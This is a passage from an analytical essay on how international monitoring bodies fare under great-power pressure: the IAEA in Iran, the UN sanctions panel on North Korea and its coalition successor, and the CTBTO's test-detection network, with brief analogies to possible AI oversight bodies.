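In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept closer monitoring than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions. In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. These reports did not keep the United States in the deal because Trump objected to its terms.

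Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons normally use. It also reduced the agency's access in stages.

| Date | What Iran did | What the agency lost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the deal's additional checks | Short-notice visits beyond declared sites, and access to camera recordings |
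| June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras after the Board criticised it | Its record of how many centrifuges Iran was making |
| September 2023 | Barred several experienced inspectors | About a third of its core group of inspectors for Iran |
| June 2025 | Suspended cooperation after the Israeli and American strikes | All inspections for several weeks, and the bombed sites ever since |
| Autumn 2026 | Admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant | Every other site |

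Iran's safeguards agreement lets it reject individual inspectors, but Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called its use of this right "disproportionate and unprecedented". The inspectors it rejected knew the enrichment plants best, and the agency could not quickly replace their experience. Iran presented the decision as a response to Western pressure at the Board.

### From the June 2025 strikes to the November 2026 meeting

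On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The war lasted 12 days.

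Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June under a law its parliament had passed. It cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency withdrew its remaining inspectors in early July.

Grossi faced personal threats. Kayhan, a hardline newspaper whose editor the supreme leader appoints, wrote that he was an Israeli spy and that Iran should put him on trial and execute him if he came. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, suggested that Grossi's wish to visit the bombed sites might be "malign". The United States, Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats, and Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that his government was threatening the agency's staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Austria had given Grossi round-the-clock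 police protection because of a threat from Iran.

Grossi stayed in his post and kept negotiating despite the threats. In September 2025 he and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to his statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). They still had no access to the bombed ones. By then the agreement was collapsing. The UN had restored its old sanctions on Iran in late September, after talks on the nuclear deal failed. Iran formally ended the agreement in November, when the Board passed another critical resolution.

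On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials, and struck missile sites, airfields and military command centres. The war also damaged nuclear facilities and was not over by autumn. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

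At that meeting the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. After the 2006 referral, the Council had passed several rounds of sanctions, which needed the consent of Russia and China. This time both countries joined Iran in a statement saying that the referral lacked a legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October, he could only ask Iran again for access.

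Inspectors visited Bushehr, a power reactor that runs on Russian fuel, a few days after the referral. When the Board met on 19 November, Bushehr was still the only place they had inspected that quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They had not entered the bombed sites for 17 months, long enough for several consecutive large AI training runs.

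### The missing uranium

The most serious gap concerns uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the strikes began. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reports that the agency's guidelines call for a check every month, but that it has made none since the strikes. Grossi has said that the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

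His figure follows from arithmetic. Enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, though Fischer points out that countries with long experience of making bombs use half that amount or less. If inspectors returned and found nine-tenths of the stock, the missing tenth could still be enough for one weapon.

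Iran also had about 184 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kilograms enriched to up to 5 percent, according to the agency's report of September 2025. This uranium would need further enrichment to reach weapons grade, but the agency cannot account for it either. The agency has also had no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges since 2021, when it lost its monitoring of the workshops. Iran could install uncounted centrifuges in a small, hidden building and finish enriching the uranium there.

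The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors normally rely on seals, cameras and earlier measurements to show that the material in a container is the same as before, so they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. They then take the previous stock, add what the plant has produced, subtract what has left and compare the result with what they find. Nobody outside Iran knows how much uranium the bombing buried, scattered or destroyed, or how much Iran moved. Even with Iran's full cooperation, the agency might never be able to account for all of it.

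Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about in June 2025. They had planned to visit it on the day the Israeli attack began, but cancelled. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The agency has been careful in its conclusions. Its November report said that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The report did not accuse Iran of diverting uranium to weapons.

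### Who is to blame for the loss of access

The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that Iran was "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged facilities, and said the inspectors had long been ready. Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

Iran says this reverses cause and effect. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, argued in September that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" because of the strikes. In a November letter to the agency, Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was openly threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody disclosed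 or misused what the agency learned in Iran.

Iranian officials also say the agency helped prepare the first attack. In June 2025, a few days into the war, Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that the statement came too late. He said Western governments had used Grossi's "biased" report to pass the Board's resolution, and Israel had then used the resolution as a pretext for war.

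The agency's report cannot have caused the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, months before the report appeared. But the timing of the vote helped Israel justify the war, and the agency could have done little to prevent that except withhold its findings.

Baghaei also claims that any non-compliance results from the American and Israeli attacks. He is wrong about the original finding, which came a day before the first strike and concerned much older activities. He has a better case on the loss of access. Reports differ on which of these the September referral concerned. The Associated Press story published by ABC News says the Board cited the old uranium traces, while the Arms Control Association points to a June 2026 non-compliance finding over the bombed sites.

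Iran has some reason to fear that inspections would expose its sites. The United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq, and the nuclear agency's reports to its members often leak. The Associated Press saw the confidential November report on the day the agency circulated it. Aerial photographs can show the damage at Fordow and Natanz without inspectors' help. But if the agency learned the location of the new plant at Isfahan, Iran would have to trust that nobody passed it to the two governments that had already bombed the country twice.

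This explains why Iran might refuse visits, but refusing them also hides what a government secretly building a bomb would want to hide. Iran could have given the agency a written account of its uranium without endangering any inspector, and it has not done so. It might answer that its enemies could use such an account to choose targets. Neither the Western governments nor the agency can tell from outside whether Iran is protecting the uranium from attack or preparing to use it in a weapon.

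Israel's destruction of Iraq's Tamuz 1 reactor in 1981 is a warning about the second possibility. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid led Iraq to start a more determined weapons programme in secret. Inspectors continued to visit Iraq's declared sites during the 1980s but did not discover the programme until after the Gulf War.

In November 2026 the agency proposed gradual steps that would let inspectors return, and said it could start at short notice. Iran replied that it remained committed to safeguards and would resume them fully when conditions allowed. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that this would have to be part of a diplomatic agreement, so the inspectors' return now depends largely on talks between Iran and the United States.

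## The North Korea sanctions panel ended by one veto

The nuclear agency's Statute has no end date, so its disputes never threatened its legal existence. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, which investigated how the country evaded UN sanctions on its nuclear and missile programmes, needed a new mandate from the Security Council every year. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, after the Panel had begun to report on North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and the Panel closed on 30 April. Eleven governments then set up a replacement, which criticises Russia more openly than the Panel could but has no UN authority.

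### Eight experts and a one-year mandate

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and a committee of all 15 Council members oversees them. In June 2009, after a second test, the Council created the Panel of Experts to help this committee. *Resolution 1874 (2009)* required the experts to collect and analyse information on violations and recommend ways to improve enforcement. It urged governments to cooperate but gave the experts no right to enter any country.

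The UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's experts after consulting the committee, according to the United Nations. The panel had eight experts by the end, and the five permanent Council members, Japan and South Korea always had one each, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, International Crisis Group, 2024). In 2017 the remaining seat went to a South African specialist in maritime transport, according to Guterres's *Letter dated 24 April 2017 from the Secretary-General*. The other experts that year covered fields such as finance, missiles and customs.

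The experts were supposed to be independent, but some were on loan from their governments. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the American finance expert from 2015 to 2019, described the pressure on them in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024), an interview with 38 North, a website about North Korea. Near the end of her time on the panel, the United States tried to place someone on it who had represented the US government on the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries made similar changes.

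Kleine-Ahlbrandt was not on loan, and some of her work annoyed Western governments. In 2017 the Panel reported that SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries messages between banks, was still serving North Korean banks under UN sanctions. SWIFT had refused to stop when the Panel approached it privately, but cut the banks off after the report attracted press attention.

The Panel produced 20 reports, usually two a year, and the last one ran to 615 pages. The sanctions committee made little use of them. It could act only if all 15 members agreed, and it had not acted on the Panel's enforcement recommendations since 2017, according to *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (38 North, 2024), written by a former coordinator of the Panel. But many governments used the reports to improve their customs checks, and banks and insurers used them to identify ships, companies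 and account holders to avoid.

The sanctions had no end date, but the Panel needed yearly renewal because the Council had created it "for an initial period of one year" and then extended it by about a year at a time. A short term is a reasonable precaution with a new body, which may turn out to be useless. The Council kept the arrangement long after the Panel had proved its worth, perhaps because renewal caused no trouble. Every renewal passed unanimously for 14 years, including those of March 2022 and March 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

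### The vote of March 2024

North Korea began sending Russia ammunition for the war in Ukraine around September 2023, which broke a UN arms embargo that Russia had voted for. The Panel covered the shipments in its last report, in March 2024, and the annexes discussed two Russian ships, the Angara and the Maria, at length. The Angara, which governments had identified to the Panel as a known ammunition carrier, had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024). The experts were cautious about this evidence and acknowledged that they could not easily establish the scale of the trade. They also mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system.

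When talks on renewal began that month, Russia proposed that the sanctions also expire each year unless the Council renewed them. Russia could then have ended the sanctions with a single veto, and the United States refused. China disliked reports about Chinese sanctions-breakers, so the United States, Japan and South Korea tried instead to win it over by offering to publish the Panel's findings less often. The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more time, but the negotiators produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

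Thirteen members voted for renewal, Russia voted against and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's representative called the sanctions "detached from reality" and said they had not achieved their aims and placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He called the Panel a weapon of the West that published biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. China's representative agreed that sanctions should not last indefinitely.

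Some of this was true. North Korea tested more than 30 ballistic missiles in 2023 despite the sanctions. The Panel's former coordinator concedes that it relied on Western information, but says its experts checked that information themselves and repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own, which neither ever supplied. But the sanctions' failure was a reason to change them, and Russia's veto instead left them in force with nobody to monitor them.

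Russia had voted to renew the Panel a year earlier, when most of the same complaints applied. The main change since then was that Russia had started buying North Korean weapons. The American explanation, that Russia wanted to stop the Panel from reporting Russian violations, is therefore much more convincing than the Russian one. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught "red-handed".

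The Panel kept working until it closed. In April three of its experts travelled to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January, and they reported that the missile was North Korean.

### Eleven governments outside the UN

The United States said after the veto that it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The sanctions committee could have gathered evidence on its own, but Russia or China could have blocked even a request for information. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could have created a new panel. But Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would vote for one, since many saw North Korea as a distant problem and did not want a quarrel with Russia and China.

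In October 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Their founding *Joint Statement*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), presents the team as a response to the veto. The team published three reports in its first two years.

| Published | Subject | Main findings |
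|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million rounds of ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, and over 11,000 troops late that year |
| October 2025 | Hacking and IT workers | North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Workers abroad | Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, in breach of sanctions |

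The figures for 2024 come from MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the hacking figures from Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, and the worker figures from MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The team gets most of its information from its member governments. It also uses public sources and research groups' work, and its second report drew on private companies' intelligence, as 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) notes.

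### The Panel and the team compared

The team probably gets better intelligence than the Panel did in its last years. The Panel's experts could publish only what they all agreed on, so the Russian and Chinese experts could remove whatever their governments disliked. According to the former coordinator, governments became less willing to share intelligence because these objections kept the best of it out of the reports. The team has no Russian or Chinese members to object, and it lost little information without them because their governments had offered the Panel so little.

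But readers often cannot tell where the team's claims come from. Its first report attributes many of them only to "an MSMT participating state". One unnamed government supplied the figure of up to 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. The two estimates may cover different types of ammunition, which would explain part of the gap. The team printed both, so readers can at least see the disagreement. Either number would be a major breach of the embargo.

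The estimate of North Korean workers abroad is also very uncertain, mainly because of China. The team put the number at 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, which together account for nearly all of the worldwide total and its uncertainty. Only Chinese and Russian officials could readily narrow these ranges, and the team of eleven other governments has no way to make them do it, just as the Panel had none.

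The team has not reported faster than the Panel did. Almost 15 months passed between the Panel's last report and the team's first, and in that time North Korea sent troops to fight for Russia. The team's third report came eleven months after its second. The former coordinator had hoped that a successor would publish about four times a year, with short reports on incidents as they happened. Each of the team's reports also covers only one subject, whereas the Panel reported on the whole range of sanctions twice a year. The information is still recent when it appears, though. The first report covered events up to a month before publication.

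The team is much franker about Russia and China than the Panel was. Kleine-Ahlbrandt said that pressure from governments had made the Panel's reports shorter and more diluted, and that the experts kept some material by moving it to the annexes. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to one of its reports. The team directly accuses Russia of breaking Council resolutions and lists the serial numbers of Russian military aircraft that carried North Korean missiles.

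The team may be less frank about its own members. Kleine-Ahlbrandt wrote a section of a 2019 Panel report on how the sanctions obstructed humanitarian aid. Aid groups and almost every government praised the section, but the United States did not, because it was responsible for many of the delays. The United States and ten of its allies and partners jointly publish the team's reports, and they are unlikely to include a similar section about themselves.

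Early responses to the team's work have been better than several former officials expected. They had thought other countries would ignore any body outside the UN, and Aaron Arnold, a former Panel member, warned that the team would lack legitimacy without a Council resolution, according to RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024). After the October 2025 report, Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering North Korean IT workers' earnings and froze some assets, and Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger. Laos confirmed that 19 North Koreans named in the report had entered the country and said they had all left by 2025, though it denied that several of the listed companies existed. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes these responses but mistakes the team's work for the UN's.

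The team followed one of the Panel's better practices by warning 35 countries about its findings before publishing the 2026 report, so they could reply. But only a few governments have acted so far, mostly against individuals they could pursue with few consequences for themselves. Getting China and Russia to act would be much harder, and they host nearly all the workers. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions over North Korean hacking and labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026), but these governments were already willing to act.

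North Korea has called the team "illegal" (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*) and a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*), but it would presumably object to any monitor. The doubts of governments with less at stake are more serious. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body mandated by the Council, and suggests that it admit more countries and explain more about how it works. That September, the team still had only its eleven founding members. They urged the Council to bring back the Panel with the same strength and structure as before, in a statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026). This suggests that they did not consider their team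 a full substitute.

### What the expiry date decided

Russia objected to both the Panel and the sanctions in March 2024. The Panel ended five weeks later, while the sanctions still bound every UN member in late 2026. The same countries could veto Council decisions on both, but only the Panel had a mandate that would expire without a vote to renew it. The sanctions stayed in force unless the Council ended them.

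A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. The Panel's supporters had to pass one every year to renew it, so Russia could end the Panel with a veto even though 13 members voted to keep it. If the Council had created the Panel without an end date, Russia would have had to pass a resolution to close it. Russia would have needed eight other votes, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the resolution. The yearly deadline also gave Russia and China bargaining power before the vote, which is why the Panel's supporters offered to publish less.

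Russia and China had a fair complaint about permanent measures, because one supporter with a veto can keep them in force after most countries want to end them. A mandate without an end date also keeps a body in existence without ensuring that it can act. The sanctions committee has no expiry date and outlasted the Panel, but it can act only if all its members agree. In August 2026 it had no chair, because the Council had not agreed on who should lead its committees that year. If the Panel had been permanent but had needed all its experts to agree, it might have survived but published very little about Russia.

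The Panel also differed from a treaty inspectorate. North Korea never consented to the Panel's work, which the Council imposed, and the Panel had no inspectors there. Its closure does not show that a great power could abolish a treaty body like the IAEA or the OPCW. It is more relevant to temporary Council mandates, such as the one to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, which Russia also ended by veto in 2017.

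The difference also affects how easily other governments can replace what they lose. The Panel worked largely from intelligence, satellite images, shipping data and financial records, which the eleven governments could already access. They could not have replaced inspectors who had a legal right to enter a state's buildings. A coalition-run AI body would likewise have no legal right to enter data centres in countries that had not joined it.

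## The nuclear test monitoring organisation without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. The United States, Russia and China are among the countries whose ratification it still needs. The Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty (the CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear tests anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's. The United States has withheld money from the organisation and Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the treaty, yet all three powers remain members. The main gap in the CTBTO's monitoring is very small explosions. Inspectors on the ground might identify these, but the CTBTO cannot send any until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out such a test.

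### Why the treaty is not in force

Governments had argued about inspections since the early days of test ban talks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty that governments signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out the underground tests that needed inspectors.

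Scientists worked on how to detect nuclear tests long before diplomats agreed on a full ban. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976, spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty later adopted. Governments could therefore build the treaty on techniques their own experts had already tested together. Daley calls the group an imperfect model for other fields because it took so long and could rely on existing arms control institutions.

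Negotiators in Geneva could adopt the treaty only by consensus, and their talks ended without it on 9 August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it a month later by 158 votes to 3.

The General Assembly vote got around the consensus rule, but the treaty sets an even harder condition for coming into force. All 44 states it names must ratify it, and it takes effect 180 days later. By the end of 2025 only 35 had ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Any one of these nine can keep the treaty out of force indefinitely.

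The signatories created a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to prepare the verification system, and its secretariat started work the following March. The CTBTO is still this commission, since the permanent organisation will exist only once the treaty is in force. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff and a yearly budget of about $139 million. Every signatory belongs to it, including those that have not ratified. Its task is to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, so the nine countries blocking the treaty also prolong the commission's work. No country can close it by vetoing an annual renewal, the way Russia closed the UN panel on North Korea.

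### From sensor to government

The CTBTO's network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories as meeting its technical standards. The stations use four technologies.

| Technology | What it picks up | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 170 | 155 |
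| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record the waves from an explosion, and analysts use signals from several stations to locate it. But a chemical explosion can produce similar waves. Radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear by collecting radioactive material from the air, but only if some of the material escapes and the wind carries it to a station. They may therefore detect nothing from a well-sealed underground test.

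The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which has 103 staff, more than any other part of the secretariat. The centre looks for suspicious events and shares the raw data and its own analysis with all signatories. It leaves each government to decide, usually with the help of a national data centre, whether anyone has broken the treaty. The CTBTO trains analysts and supplies equipment so that poorer countries can do this too, and two more national centres opened in 2025.

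This arrangement gives a great power less reason to attack the head or the staff than it had at the OPCW, because neither decides whether a state is guilty. A government that distrusts the secretariat can also analyse the data itself. But nobody has the authority to settle the matter when governments disagree about what the data show.

Host countries still have some control over the evidence. Several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data in the days after a fatal explosion at a missile test site in August 2019, and Russia said that sending data was voluntary. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, Israel has complained that some stations in the Middle East do not provide data. Israel gives the region's weak coverage as one of its reasons for not ratifying the treaty. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed agreements with the CTBTO on their stations. Slow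 customs clearance can also delay spare parts.

A country cannot stop the seismic waves from a nuclear test from reaching its neighbours' stations. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes an AI monitoring network modelled partly on the CTBTO. One difficulty is that AI training produces no signal comparable to seismic waves.

### Six North Korean tests

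North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017, and the network detected every test. No other country has declared a nuclear test this century. The network was far from complete at the time of the first test. Seven months later it still had only about 240 stations, with another 80 to build, according to The Washington Times (2007).

Seismic stations could easily detect the 2006 explosion, but they could not prove that it was nuclear. The proof came from a station near Yellowknife, in northern Canada, which detected traces of radioactive material from the test.

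The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them, so they do not show how well it would detect a test that a country tried to hide. The CTBTO (2026) says the network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, or roughly 3 percent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It may miss smaller explosions or record them too faintly to identify.

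### Withheld and late dues

President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 (Nikitin, 2016, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Approval needed a two-thirds majority, but only 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it. George W. Bush's administration opposed the treaty but did not withdraw the US signature.

In 2002 the United States decided to stop paying for the CTBTO's preparations for on-site inspections because it doubted that they would work. This saved about $800,000 a year, or 3.5 percent of American dues of about $23 million. The amount was too small to do the CTBTO much harm, and other countries kept the work going. In November 2010 the CTBTO held a simulated inspection in Jordan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2010). In 2025 the CTBTO had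 33 staff working on inspections and was preparing a large exercise in Namibia, the first of its kind since 2014.

Ordinary US budget trouble cost the CTBTO much more than the US refusal to fund on-site inspections. The State Department asked for only $14 million for the CTBTO in 2006, citing cuts across the board. It meant to ask for more the next year but missed an internal deadline. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote. The refusal to fund inspections can account for only about $5 million of that debt. Officials in Vienna worried that other countries would stop paying too.

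The Bush administration's political appointees did not seem troubled by losing the vote, and pointed out that the United States would still receive the data. The loss did mean that the CTBTO could not employ Americans until the United States paid its arrears. But the CTBTO had not used its strongest form of pressure, cutting off the data. Doing so might have led the United States to switch off the stations on its own territory.

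Late payment became a problem again in 2025.

| Date | Payment of that year's dues |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | The CTBTO had collected 95 percent of the dues payable in dollars and 93 percent of those payable in euros |
| End of 2025 | Collection had fallen to about 84 percent in both currencies. China and Russia had paid in full and the United States in part |
| 26 July 2026 | 94 countries had paid in full. China and Russia had paid in part and the United States had paid nothing |
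| 23 August 2026 | 95 countries had paid in full. The three great powers' positions had not changed |

The collection rates come from the annual report, and the countries' positions come from the CTBTO's regularly updated *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). If the dues matched the budget, the CTBTO was short by about $13 million and 10 million euros at the end of 2025. The United States is probably the main cause, because its share is so large. It had paid nothing towards its 2026 dues by August of that year. That payment may simply have been late, but the United States had not finished paying its 2025 dues by the end of 2025 either.

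The shortfall came as the signatories were freezing the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation. Many stations are old, and more than 130 needed maintenance or technical help in 2025. The signatories let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of an earlier $26.1 million surplus, mostly to look after the stations. In Bustani's time, by contrast, late payments to the OPCW went back to its members. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (European External Action Service, 2026), the EU asked what the CTBTO would do if dues remained unpaid. An underfunded network keeps working for a time, but more of its equipment fails each year, and governments may not notice until they need a station that has stopped working.

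Russia put a different kind of pressure on the treaty in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification, saying it was matching the American position. This left 35 of the required ratifications in place, down from the 36 reported in FAS's *Update on Comprehensive Test Ban, & More from CRS* (2016). The withdrawal did not change the treaty's legal position, because eight other countries were already blocking its entry into force. Russia remained a signatory and kept its place in the commission.

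### Why countries outside the treaty stay in the network

The great powers have a selfish reason to take part: they want the data. In 2007, American intelligence officials argued for supporting the CTBTO because it could put stations in places the United States could not reach, including China and Iran. Both countries had admitted the CTBTO because they had signed the treaty. Seismic waves from a Chinese test would reach American sensors elsewhere, but the stations in China could pick up other evidence.

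China has the same interest in what happens in other countries. It hosts several stations, and the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station there in 2025. China's national data centre also runs one of the network's radionuclide laboratories, according to the CTBTO. Hosting a sensor that detects explosions reveals much less about a country's weapons than admitting inspectors to its laboratories would.

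The United States also hosts stations. In 2025, the year it fell behind on its dues, it still gave the CTBTO voluntary help in money or in kind, which suggests that it valued at least some of the work. But countries receive the data whether or not they have paid, so wanting the data gives them more reason to stay in the network than to pay on time.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. According to *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*, he said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. China denied the accusation.

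Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network. The United States was using the network's data to reach a conclusion that the CTBTO had not.

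In a second statement, published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of a 500-tonne explosion, and nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

Floyd's two statements are consistent, but the first did not mention that the network had recorded anything, and people could easily take it to mean that China was innocent. He had also overstated the network's abilities in October 2025, when he said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). In fact, it might miss explosions well below 500 tonnes. A body that depends on governments' trust would do better to state such limits before someone accuses a member of exploiting them.

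The American case has weaknesses too. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", but the CTBTO's coordinates place the two events almost 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates for such faint events can be far off, so this does not disprove his claim, but he needs to explain the second event. On the other hand, DiNanno had said that China was preparing tests in the range of hundreds of tonnes. Decoupling could hide an explosion of that size, so the CTBTO's failure to identify a test does not clear China. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) concludes that the data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks are inconclusive.

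If the treaty were in force, its members could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The accuser and the accused are both among the nine countries whose failure to ratify the treaty keeps it from taking effect. Daley's history of the earlier talks suggests that inspections would not end every argument. Opponents of a test ban assumed that cheats could easily decouple a test, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do so undetected. Scientists could narrow the disagreement, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept.

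The United States has meanwhile tried to improve its own ability to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. If this work succeeds, the United States may be able to make a stronger case next time, but other governments will have to trust its analysis unless it shares the method and the data.

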